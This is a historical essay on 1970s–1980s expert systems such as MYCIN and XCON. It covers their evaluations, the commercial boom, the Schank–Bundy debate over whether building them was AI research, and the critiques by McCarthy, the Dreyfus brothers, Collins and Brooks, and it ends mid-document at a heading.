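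MYCIN and eight people at Stanford were given the same written summaries of ten patients and prescribed drugs for each. The people were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and they could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated a prescription acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

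| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
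| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, and the student's and resident's low scores may account for much of that. It is safe to conclude that MYCIN did about as well as good specialists. It also used fewer drugs than the physicians who had treated the patients. Both covered every treatable organism, but the physicians had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough.

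MYCIN performed best, but its rating was only 65 percent, partly because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done, but the other four rejected the prescription because they wanted a second drug as well.

Yu and colleagues described MYCIN's techniques as coming from artificial intelligence and attributed much of its success to its knowledge base, which covered meningitis more fully than most physicians could. The program also did not overlook rare diseases. Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable organism were for one patient with tuberculous meningitis, whose week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue. Crediting the knowledge base agrees with Feigenbaum's explanation, but the study did not test it by comparing MYCIN with a program that had the same rules and a different inference engine,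 or the same engine and fewer rules. The study also did not test MYCIN on a ward. People had already examined the patients and written the summaries, and the researchers left open whether physicians would accept such a program and whether patients would benefit.

### R1 at the Digital Equipment Corporation

The commercial evidence came mainly from XCON, which John McDermott usually called R1. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from many options, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets and cables, and somebody had to check that nothing was missing and work out where everything went. McDermott recounted in *The Formative Years* that DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for the job. He built a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months, and DEC agreed to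 support further work.

In *R1* (1980), McDermott counted 772 rules in the first release. Of these, 480 were about configuring computers, and people often give that number as the total. The rest contained more general knowledge that the program needed to use them. The program had roughly tripled in size since the prototype, because dealing with special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The growth surprised McDermott, since the prototype could already configure simple orders.

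The way R1 worked supported Feigenbaum's argument more directly than its commercial success did. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with three ways to continue at each step on average, which makes about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible paths. McDermott had expected the program to propose partial layouts and reject the bad ones, but it rarely had to go back, because the conditions of its rules were specific enough to pick out an acceptable next step. Feigenbaum's side saw this as evidence that a program could use knowledge to solve problems that it could not solve by search.

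DEC tested the program in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first configuration, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details finer than those human configurers normally worked out.

The program had more trouble in regular use. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders, although DEC had expected the program to get at least 90 percent right. The reports fell about equally into five types: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the component database, errors in the data that people had entered, and false alarms. Only the first two were faults in the program's configuration knowledge, so the rules were at fault in perhaps one order in six. Fifty orders had been too few to show how much knowledge the program lacked.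 It improved with use, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University.

Estimates of XCON's value vary. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* estimated the savings at $25 million a year, while DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system together. Communications of the ACM adds that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. Even at a generous $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, so DEC could still have saved far more than it spent on them. A company with fewer or simpler orders might not have, and needing a permanent staff of experts weakened the case that expert systems could automate expertise.

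It is less clear whether R1 was good AI research. DEC had failed with conventional programming, which suggests that the rule-based approach helped, and McDermott doubted that traditional tools could have done the job nearly as quickly. But he also wrote that the task did not push the state of the art very hard, and that most of the effort had gone into explaining to people at DEC why AI tools suited the problem and why they required a different attitude to programming.

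A reader's comment on *AI memories*, a blog post by someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, gives a less flattering account of the program. The reader, who had helped move it from Carnegie Mellon into DEC, recalled that new rules often sent it into endless loops, and that its developers used a counter to force the rules into a fixed order. The reader added that some of the hardest work was done in ordinary code outside the rules. According to McDermott, the first version did handle two subtasks in ordinary code, but his team replaced that code with about 25 rules when they rebuilt the program in 1980. The rebuilding also reduced the total from about 750 rules to 500, because knowledge added one piece at a time had become redundant and convoluted.

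### The boom and the Fifth Generation

According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that companies could use to judge the technology's worth. They judged the technology favorably, and many of the researchers went into business. Friedland and others had already founded Intelligenetics in 1979 to sell software to molecular biologists. About 20 people, including Feigenbaum, founded Teknowledge in 1981. McDermott started the Carnegie Group. Peter Hart and Richard Duda, whose textbook on pattern recognition had been one of the field's first, founded Syntelligence in 1983. Hart recalled that a new firm seemed to appear every week.

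Teknowledge at first sold mainly training. Denny Brown, who ran its courses, told the Computer History Museum that customers could choose a one-day briefing for executives, a week's overview, or five weeks of intensive teaching based on Stanford's master's program in AI. Some stayed for six months to build their own system under supervision. By 1984, a programmer who had worked on an expert system could choose among employers. Brad Allen, who had worked on one at Carnegie Mellon, talked to all the companies before joining Inference, where he helped build the shell ART.

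Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two other companies, both of which grew out of MIT, sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for the language.

The products were uneven. *AI memories* describes Teknowledge's standard demonstration, a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. The author asked for something more serious, and the company replied that it lacked the resources. At a conference in 1984, the author heard a man from United Airlines say that the airline's in-house system for setting fares brought in more than $100 million a year. The author assumed he had misspoken, though others in the audience believed him.

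Governments joined in because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a campaign to present the project as a threat to the American economy. He warned that Japan had already overtaken the United States in making televisions and motorcycles, and would do the same in computing unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

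Governments and industry responded with large programs. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, by then called DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles, assuming that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers were faster. An American industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, took on Lenat's Cyc. Britain launched the Alvey program, and European countries jointly set up ESPRIT. Feigenbaum now had three companies and a national campaign that depended on the claim that knowledge was the key to AI. But he had made that claim long before it could attract such money, and the MYCIN evaluation also preceded the boom.

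Feigenbaum had spent years insisting that expert systems were AI, and McDermott presented R1 at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference in 1980. Even so, promoters often preferred the label "expert systems" because it was less controversial than "AI". In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), who built such systems themselves, blamed the "flamboyant quality" of both terms for encouraging unrealistic expectations.

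The market for expert systems had collapsed by the early 1990s, but Feigenbaum kept his standing. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence elected him a fellow in 1990, according to *Edward Feigenbaum's CV*. In 1994 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, who had built pioneering speech recognition systems. The award committee honored both men for large-scale artificial intelligence systems and for showing the technology's practical importance, so it treated applied work as an achievement of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field simply disowned expert systems, although the committee represented computer science as a whole and could not speak for every AI researcher. It gave no further awards for AI until after 2010.

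## The 1980s: was building an expert system AI research?

People who agreed with Feigenbaum that MYCIN and XCON were AI could still disagree about whether building another program of the same kind was AI research. This had become a practical question by the early 1980s, because students were submitting expert systems as doctoral theses, companies were hiring people to build them, and conference referees had to decide whether a paper about another one contributed anything to the field.

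Roger Schank gave the bluntest answer in *The Current State Of AI*, an opinion piece published in early 1983 in AI Magazine, the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). His laboratory at Yale wrote programs that read and interpreted short stories.

### Schank's complaint

Schank saw two possible goals for AI. As a science, it would try to find out how people think and state its theories precisely enough for a computer to run them. As a technology, it would try to get computers to do remarkable new things, usually things that only people had done before. The flaw he noticed in the second goal is that once a computer does such a thing, it is no longer something only people can do, so it drops out of AI.

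Schank thought that most new expert systems fell short on both counts, because researchers were adding one more piece of knowledge to an existing technique. This reminded him of his student days in linguistics, when foreign students could earn an American doctorate by applying transformational grammar, the latest formal method for describing sentences, to their native language. He saw an expert system for producing paint as the same sort of exercise. He denied that it was excellent science or even serious technology: "It is applied AI and should be treated as such."

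Schank thought expert systems still posed research problems, such as how a system could learn from experience by changing a rule that failed, or reorganize its initial knowledge as it grew. He also believed that human expertise lay more in memorable cases than in rules, and suggested an automated judge as a good first attempt at reasoning from cases. But few people writing new sets of rules were working on such problems. He applauded the effort to bring expert systems to market, if they were ready, but objected to treating finishing a technology as the same as changing it.

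He then proposed a test: "an AI program that does not learn is no AI program." He counted a program as learning if it changed as a result of its own actions. He admitted that this would disqualify most people in the field, including himself, since almost none of the programs written at Yale changed with experience. His example was a story-reading program that is given one story three times running. If it neither gets bored nor notices the repetition, he wrote, it is hard to believe that it is intelligent.

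MYCIN and XCON both fail this test. They improved a great deal over the years, but only because people edited their rules. Arthur Samuel's checkers program and Rosenblatt's perceptron seem to pass.

A reader could also use Schank's article to defend the best expert systems, which do better by two of its other standards. Schank wrote that a program counts as AI technology if somebody wants it, it really works, and it draws on earlier scientific work in AI. XCON met all three conditions. Later in the article, he suggested that the best working definition of a successful contribution to AI might be a program whose inner workings also apply to similar problems in completely different areas. MYCIN's inference engine had already been applied this way in PUFF, the program for lung disease.

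### The money behind the distinction

Schank pointed out that governments and industry gave little money to psychology, philosophy and linguistics, the subjects a science of the mind would most resemble. AI researchers had been much better funded, mostly by large ARPA grants, because their sponsors expected useful technology. Some professors and students could ignore that expectation, but he thought the field as a whole could not.

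Schank said that the entire future of AI depended on the success of the AI companies. If business decided that AI had failed, he did not believe ARPA could withstand the pressure to stop funding it, and universities would no longer want AI researchers. If the companies succeeded, the field would need master's degrees, people would study it to get jobs, and it would become "established and stodgie". Either way, he expected to lose the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, in which purists had worried about essentially insoluble problems.

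This resembles Gieryn's account of John Tyndall, who stressed the usefulness of science to one audience and its purity to another. Schank needed sponsors to see expert systems as a product of AI, but he did not want students to mistake building them for research. Unlike Tyndall, he made both points to the same readers and told them the two were in tension.

His proposed standard also suited his own plans. He wanted every new AI thesis to address learning, the direction he hoped to take in his own research. But most of his laboratory's earlier work failed the same standard, so it is hard to dismiss his argument as simple self-promotion.

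### Bundy's reply

Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh replied to Schank's article in the magazine's last issue of the year. In *The Nature of AI*, Bundy (1983) wrote that the article contained "enough opinions for four men" and that he agreed with one of the four men and disagreed with the other three.

Bundy first rejected Schank's learning test. Someone who clarifies a vague term may rule out some of its uses, he wrote, but must pay attention to how most people use it and how others have defined it. Otherwise, words mean whatever the speaker wants, as they do for Humpty Dumpty. Schank admitted that the test excluded most existing work in AI, and Bundy asked what people should call that work instead. He could make sense of the test only if AI meant building a complete artificial person. In that case, he argued, a program would also have to sing and dance, as people do, and AI would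 not exist until someone had achieved all of it.

This objection is convincing against the test as a definition of AI, but less so against learning as a research priority. Schank had said that his maxim would not have made much sense in the past, and was reasonable now only because researchers had a better idea of what a program needed to learn. A field can raise its standards for new theses in this way without excluding its earlier work. The objection applies because Schank made the higher standard a requirement for work to count as AI.

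Bundy also thought the choice between science and technology left out what most AI researchers did. Very few put in the development work that a commercial product requires, and very few ran the experiments needed to show that a program thinks as people do. Most tried to write a program for a task that no program had performed before, and in doing so invented computational techniques or explored old ones. He called this "mainstream AI" and made it a third part of the field. In a later chapter, *What kind of field is AI?* (1990), he renamed two of the parts and suggested how to judge each.

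| Part of the field | Bundy's name for it in 1990 | What its researchers do | Closest analogy | How to judge the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge engineering | Applied AI | Build products with existing techniques | Engineering | The product works and fills a need |
| Computational psychology | Cognitive science | Model human or animal thought | Physics | In experiments, the model behaves as people or animals do |
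| Mainstream AI | Basic AI | Invent techniques and study their properties | Applied mathematics | The technique is clear, powerful, simple, complete and correct |

MYCIN's rule about skin lesions and *Pseudomonas*, which could send a simple inference engine into a loop, shows how the division works. The loop comes from backward chaining and would arise in any subject, so studying it is mainstream AI. Whether physicians look for the lesion only when they already suspect the bacterium is a question for computational psychology. Getting a dependable program onto a hospital ward is knowledge engineering, and the link between the lesion and the bacterium is medicine.

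Nils Nilsson, a senior researcher at SRI, had already made the comparison with applied mathematics in the same magazine, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1982). He held that AI was mainly about languages for representing knowledge and techniques for manipulating it. He thought researchers should usually care more about the form of these languages than about what people used them to describe, with common-sense knowledge as a notable exception. Feigenbaum held nearly the opposite view, that a program's power came from its specialist content. If Nilsson was right, most of the work of building an expert system was not AI research, however well the program performed.

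### When another rule-based system counts

Bundy thought building another expert system could be research if it taught people something about what rule-based programs can and cannot do, and if the result was at least mildly surprising. His example was Max Bramer's difficulty in implementing MYCIN in EMYCIN. Since EMYCIN was MYCIN with the medical rules removed, one would expect putting them back to be easy. Bundy even defended the linguists whom Schank had mocked, because they had been finding out the limits of their grammatical apparatus.

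But he agreed that most such systems were uninteresting as research. Their builders did not see that a program's limitations might be the most useful thing to report, and usually tried to hide them for fear of losing a doctorate. Referees encouraged this. Bundy's 1990 chapter describes the typical result, a paper on an expert system for diagnosing the diseases of bees. The writer explains the diseases and why they matter at length, and adds at the end that the program is rule-based. Such a paper explained almost nothing about how the program worked, so nobody could build on it.

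Two researchers who disagreed about the nature of AI had therefore reached nearly the same verdict on most new expert systems. Schank's distinction between applying a technique and changing it holds up, as does his view that applying one should not be enough for a doctorate. But it does not follow that the resulting program is not AI. An ordinary bridge is still a product of engineering even if its builders discovered nothing about bridges.

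Bundy's scheme also allows the same kind of work to lose value over time. He counted showing that a technique applies to a new domain as an advance, but he wanted to weigh every advance by its novelty. The lung program deserved credit in 1977, when it was still unclear whether MYCIN's engine would work outside its original field, but the fiftieth such demonstration would deserve very little. Feigenbaum's defense of knowledge engineering holds up under this scheme whenever the engineer had to invent a new tool. When a company added knowledge to a shell it had bought, it usually had no advance to report.

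Referees had no agreed way of making these judgments. Bundy recalled that when he chaired the program of a major AI conference, the referees disagreed about whether to accept more than half of the papers. Referees who were harsher than others on one kind of paper were more lenient on another, so the disagreement did not come only from some being stricter. Careers depended on these decisions, which varied with what each referee thought AI was.

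John McCarthy, then president of AAAI, was also worried about research. His message "Artificial Intelligence Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research" appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Bundy's reply (Vol. 4 No. 4, 1983). In another presidential message a year later (Vol. 5 No. 3, 1984), he called for better standards.

### The panel in Austin

About 800 researchers attended AAAI's first conference, at Stanford in 1980. More than 3,000 people came to the 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, and the organizers turned away another 1,000, according to John Gavin, who wrote to the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* (1984) afterward. Many of the newcomers worked in business or government. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a session at this conference called "The Dark Ages of AI", where Schank said that the companies' software should not be confused with AI.

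McDermott opened with a worst case in which the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsed within five years because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll. Japan's Fifth Generation project and every startup would also fail, and the large companies would lose interest. There would then be no money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

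McDermott said that some people called this condition the "AI Winter", so the phrase was already in use. It had prompted someone to ask him whether nuclear winter was what happened when the funding for nuclear weapons ran out. McDermott did not think that his scenario, or even a milder version, was very likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. He asked the panel whether expectations were too high and whose fault that was.

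Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had just come from a seminar on AI that the writer Isaac Asimov organized for people from all walks of life. Most of the attendees made essentially no distinction between AI and computers in general, so the boundary that divided researchers barely existed for the public. Waldrop also defended applied work by pointing out that engineers who wanted better steam engines had to understand heat, which led to thermodynamics.

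Schank spoke next and began with a joke at his own expense. He had told Oliver Selfridge, one of the field's pioneers, that his new educational software company took some of its ideas from AI but that there was no AI in its programs. Selfridge replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?"

Schank also described a real estate developer who wanted to build an industrial park in which every tenant made expert systems, and who believed that such a system already contained everything a person knew. An ARPA representative had complained of having more research money than there were researchers to spend it on. Schank recalled that another AI researcher, Eugene Charniak, had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had expected to solve the problems he was working on within a decade, but he had not, and he now said that fifty years might not be enough.

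Schank said it mattered very much what big business believed, but not what the press or the public believed. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had often learned the subject from a book. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, and the company presidents to then complain to people at the level of the secretary of defense. The startups founded by AI researchers worried him less. As they learned to make products, their products looked less like AI. He called these products derivatives of AI and objected to them only if the field produced nothing else. He feared that newcomers would "begin to believe that a Ph.D means building another expert system."

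This was a harder line than he had taken in print. In 1983 he had counted ordinary expert systems as applied AI, but in Austin he said they were not AI at all. He also changed his test, now saying that AI meant making machines intelligent and understanding how thinking works, without repeating that a program must learn. These changes suggest that he cared less about any one definition than about protecting the kind of research he thought the boom was crowding out. That concern had some basis. He told the audience that doing science had become the least appealing job on the market, since it was easier to join a startup than to set up a university laboratory.

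Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, disagreed about how much harm the boom was doing. He expected a shakeout among the companies and many failures, but also enough important successes to keep people interested. During his roughly three years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, practically every project involving computers had run into trouble, yet the government kept buying such systems. Scientists were doing engineers' work because the new industry had no engineers of its own yet, so he saw nothing wrong with companies training their own staff and thought the field had room for both.

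B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University introduced himself as one of the few academics who had not gone into business. The printed version of his talk is garbled in places, but its main points are clear. He thought that AI had more than justified itself, because the idea that thinking is a form of computation would matter greatly to philosophy and psychology. He also thought that people were diluting AI by reducing it to expert systems, expert systems to rules, and rules to Lisp, so that someone who wrote a program in Lisp now believed he was doing AI. He wanted researchers to keep insisting that AI was something else.

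Chandrasekaran described the problems that companies could solve as rich in knowledge and poor in problem solving. Feigenbaum had described expert systems in almost the same terms in 1977, but he was explaining why they were intelligent. Chandrasekaran concluded that useful systems were only about one-tenth AI. He thought such work would have been impossible without AI, but that AI might be better off if the work split away and left researchers to their own questions. He did not want to separate building things from doing research, however. Instead of an AI winter, he predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

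The last speaker was John McDermott, XCON's designer, who challenged the premise of the session. He said customers might overestimate what AI programs could do, wrongly suppose that a one-day tutorial was enough to learn how to build them, or assume that every project would succeed and that a finished system would never make mistakes. He thought that customers disappointed in any of these ways would become better informed rather than turn against the technology, and that a useful system was still an improvement even if it fell short of their hopes.

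He had limited evidence for his optimism. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history", he named several but said that he was not directly involved with them and did not know how the companies were using them. He was more confident about the Digital Equipment Corporation, which had four or five newer systems in use. He expected a much longer list in a few years. In the same discussion, he said that he saw no sharp boundary between AI and its derivatives, since each thing that researchers learned made somewhat better software possible. He was probably right that the change was gradual, but that does not make a product like Teknowledge's wine adviser AI research, because nobody learned much about intelligence from it.

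### The man who was dropping the name

The session's clearest case of renaming came from an audience member, the man from a large company. He said he had a "small AI group of four" whose members did not claim to do AI. They looked for techniques they could apply at once, and expected to become something like systems analysts. When someone worried aloud about how much AI such people knew, he answered "Very little" and said the group would be open about that.

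Schank said he would be more comfortable if the man's company spoke of smart programmers working on hard problems instead of an AI group. The man replied that his group was already giving up both "AI" and "expert systems". Schank wanted to deny these programmers the label, and they were glad to drop it, because both sides feared what customers would expect from anything called AI.

In Drew McDermott's scenario, people rename their projects after the money has gone. This man was already doing it in 1984, while companies and government agencies were still spending heavily on AI. Another speaker from the floor, a mathematician who had seen his field go from a shortage of doctorates to a glut during the 1960s, passed on a joking piece of advice for the bad years: "Find what else to call yourself." He said AI people could become computer scientists, and if that failed, some could become mathematicians.

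Buchanan (2005) wrote in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the term "artificial intelligence" was already controversial among AI researchers in 1979, before the boom. He and a few others were founding the AAAI at the time. They tried many alternatives and kept the term because they could not agree on a better one. The initials AAAI also had the advantage of resembling AAAS, the initials of the prestigious American Association for the Advancement of Science.

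### One conference or two

A student at the panel asked how the conference could go back to arguing about research instead of selling. Schank said the conference would only become more commercial, and that AAAI should run another meeting with no booths or tutorials and see who came. Gavin similarly wrote in his letter that research papers did not attract the crowds, so AAAI could move the tutorials and exhibits to a different week and place.

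Marty Kalin of De Paul University objected to any split. He sent the magazine a satirical report on a convention of astronomers in Florence in 1632. The "gazers" half regret the invention of the telescope and complain that merchants and soldiers fawn over the applied astronomers. One gazer predicts that these patrons will be disappointed and withdraw their money from everyone. The "grubbers" sell improved telescopes and ask who else will pay for better lenses. Galileo appeals for unity, and both factions suspect him of favoring the other.

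AAAI had its own reasons for caution. According to Buchanan, who later became its treasurer, the expert systems boom brought in substantial income through conference attendance, trade shows and magazine advertising. In the fall of 1984 its new president, Woodrow Bledsoe, asked a committee to look at problems with its conference. Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues wrote in *AAAI-86* the following year that researchers had complained that the technical sessions were too large for discussion, while people interested in applications found them too arcane to be relevant. The committee considered separate conferences for science and engineering, but many members of the association's council feared that this would harm the field's development. The committee chose one conference with two independent programs, because the standards for interesting science and interesting applications were different.

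The 1986 conference in Philadelphia did divide its papers this way, with science on Monday and Tuesday, engineering on Thursday and Friday, and talks for everyone on Wednesday. AAAI also hoped to hold the two programs in different places, with science at the University of Pennsylvania and engineering four blocks away at the Civic Center, where the trade show was.

The four program chairs said in a statement reposted by AAAI (2023) that they had kept a single conference "precisely because the division between science and engineering in AI is not distinct". They received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984, and accepted 187, or 23 percent. They explicitly rejected papers that "were simply implementations of current technology".

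With that rule, the association separated engineering from science, as Schank and Bundy agreed should be done, but counted both as AI. This was much closer to Bundy's solution than to what Schank had said in Austin. An engineering paper could qualify by showing that a theoretical idea was practical or by combining several approaches in a working system. John McDermott, Peter Hart of Syntelligence and Lee Erman of Teknowledge were among the judges of those papers. Drew McDermott shared the prize for the best science paper, which was on the logic of drawing conclusions from incomplete information.

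Schank returned to the question in *What Is AI, Anyway?*, published in *AI Magazine* in 1987 (Vol. 8, No. 4). The same issue included a paper, co-written by John McDermott, on an expert system that designed elevators, so the field's own magazine was still publishing both sides. By 1991 Schank was saying that programs had stopped being seen as AI because they worked.

In March 1989 AAAI began a separate conference after all, called Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence. The organizers wanted to show businesses and government agencies that AI worked, and to recognize the people who built applications as contributors to the field. Their purpose was nearly the opposite of the expulsion that some people had wanted, though a separate conference looked like one. To draw attention to the first two meetings, the organizers held them apart from the main conference. AAAI (1989) reported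 in its council minutes that the first had attracted about 100 submissions and that the association was losing members.

The new conference's organizers had to decide what counted as innovative. Herb Schorr and Alain Rappaport wrote in the preface for AAAI that they had never fully resolved this. An application might qualify by advancing the underlying AI technology, by using AI for something new, or by connecting AI with a company's ordinary data processing. Schank would have accepted only the first as research, but the organizers were willing to consider all three. From the conference's third year, the organizers held it alongside the main conference, and by 1996 the two shared a registration fee and a single volume of proceedings.

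## 1984 to 1991: what critics said expert systems lacked

AAAI's conference organizers had to decide which papers counted as research. Other critics examined the programs themselves and said they lacked everyday knowledge, practiced skill and contact with the physical world. People who found the same fault in MYCIN did not always agree on whether it meant the program was not AI or only that it was a limited kind of AI.

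### McCarthy's cholera patient

John McCarthy had been urging AI researchers to study common sense since 1958, and he applied this argument to expert systems in a lecture for the New York Academy of Sciences. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that hardly any expert systems had the common sense of an ordinary person, and that this lack made them "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned and usually failed to recognize their own limits.

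His main example was MYCIN. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through fluid loss, and the patient would probably die long before the treatment ended.

McCarthy traced the mistake to MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables could stand for. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Users answered many questions about the patient, but no variable stood for a patient either. The program therefore never compared two patients' infections, and McCarthy thought modifying it to learn from experience would be difficult.

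MYCIN also did not predict the effects of the treatments it calculated from the user's answers. In the part of the lecture called *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy explained that a physician could not ask it what might happen after a dose of penicillin, and a hospital could not ask when the patient would go home. Cholera was especially difficult because the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the damaged intestines are losing fluid. McCarthy knew of no AI system that could conveniently represent simultaneous events, and he called this a major unsolved problem.

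McCarthy doubted that more if-then rules would be enough. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or explain why there wasn't one. A rule contains the fact only as part of one procedure. He wanted programs to store facts in a form many procedures could use, and he favored logic for this.

In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, McCarthy also described a problem with standard logic. It is monotonic, meaning that adding assumptions can produce new conclusions but never remove old ones. People withdraw conclusions constantly. If you know a friend has a car, you may plan to ask for a ride, drop the plan when you hear the car is being repaired, and revive it when you learn the repair will take half an hour. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, lets a program assume that a property belongs only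 to the things that the stated facts require to have it. Given that birds and airplanes can fly, the program can conclude that camels cannot. Someone can later add that penguins are an exception without deleting anything. Researchers were still developing such methods in 1984, so no company could have bought a system with this capability.

McCarthy himself gave the best reply to the cholera example. He said that MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations, and that any physician would know to treat the diarrhea. When an audience member pressed him on whether the program needed common sense too, he answered that this was unclear in MYCIN's case. He reminded another questioner that the need for common sense "is not a truism", because MYCIN and chess programs were useful without it.

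McCarthy (1983) was more explicit about the boundary in a draft of the lecture, where he wrote that many useful expert systems embodied "a substantial amount" of artificial intelligence even though they lacked common sense. McCarthy, who had named the field, therefore counted expert systems as AI while maintaining that common sense was the field's key problem. His example shows only that MYCIN was limited AI.

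MYCIN's limits still mattered to anyone who might use it. McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell the program on cassettes for doctors' microcomputers. Some said yes, provided that someone kept it up to date. It lacked information on Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after the program was finished, and it returned "unrecognized response" for any new bacterium. Other specialists said it was nowhere near ready, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its abilities.

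### Skill that experts could not put into rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized AI since the 1960s. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argued that people stop relying on rules as they become skilled. They described five stages of skill. A novice driver changes gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and a competent driver chooses a goal and decides what to pay attention to. A proficient driver senses that the car is entering a wet curve too fast, then decides whether to brake, while an expert lifts off the accelerator without deliberating.

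Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that an expert who must state rules for a knowledge engineer falls back on the rules beginners use. In their view, a program built from those rules may become competent but will not match the expert. To test the role of calculation in chess, they had the master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one per second. Although the addition left little attention for calculating moves, he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The experiment suggests that strong players rely heavily on recognition, but it does not rule out a set of rules that could produce equally good moves.

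MYCIN is a difficult case for the Dreyfus brothers' theory. In the 1979 evaluation, it matched Stanford's specialists on hard cases, although everyone worked from written summaries. If specialists' intuition depends partly on seeing the patient, they could not use that part of it in the test. The brothers made an exception for XCON because people who configured computers by hand also worked the problem out step by step.

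Feigenbaum believed that a knowledge engineer could recover knowledge that experts could not simply recite, but the Dreyfuses disagreed. Even if the Dreyfuses were right, they had shown only that an expert system was a poor expert. Their argument also applied to other symbolic AI, including McCarthy's logic and Roger Schank's story-reading programs, so researchers in those areas could not use it to exclude expert systems from AI without also excluding their own work.

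The sociologist Harry Collins treated tacit knowledge as something groups share. In the early 1970s he had studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that rules make sense only to someone who already shares the practices behind them, and that computers seem to manage without this background because their users supply it.

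MYCIN's streptococcus rule, for example, requires an organism that grows in chains, but someone with laboratory training has to look through the microscope, decide whether the growth counts as a chain, and rate the certainty as an 8 or a 9. A member of McCarthy's audience had made a related point about safety, saying that at least two of the three actors (the program, the physician and the patient) needed common sense.

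Collins gives a good reason to credit medical competence to MYCIN and its user together instead of to the program alone. This counts against selling MYCIN as a replacement for a physician, but it would count against calling MYCIN AI only if AI had to take a full part in human society, which no program of the time did.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, thought AI should have started with perception and movement rather than reasoning. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings, while language and expert knowledge arrived very late. He inferred that reasoning might be fairly simple once a creature could perceive and act. His robots had no central store of facts about the world and instead sensed their surroundings again whenever they needed information.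 Each had several layers of control that linked sensors to movement. One layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot wander.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks gave his own version of the cholera case. He wrote that if a patient had a ruptured aorta and was losing a pint of blood a minute, MYCIN would look for a bacterial cause. He blamed abstraction, which he considered the hard part of intelligence. MYCIN's builders had already done it for the program by deciding which features of a sick person mattered and reducing them to a short list of symbols. He accused AI researchers of solving one part of a problem and declaring the rest to be outside AI.

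This criticism resembles Lighthill's complaint that the intelligence in such programs belonged to the people who wrote them. Brooks's alternative was also limited, since a robot built to cross a cluttered office could not choose an antibiotic. His evidence did not show that the same approach would eventually work in medicine or chemistry. If AI requires contact with the world, founding programs such as the Logic Theorist and Samuel's checkers player would not count as AI either. Brooks called the older approach "classical AI", so he was arguing that it was mistaken while still calling it AI.

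### Lenat and Feigenbaum's reply

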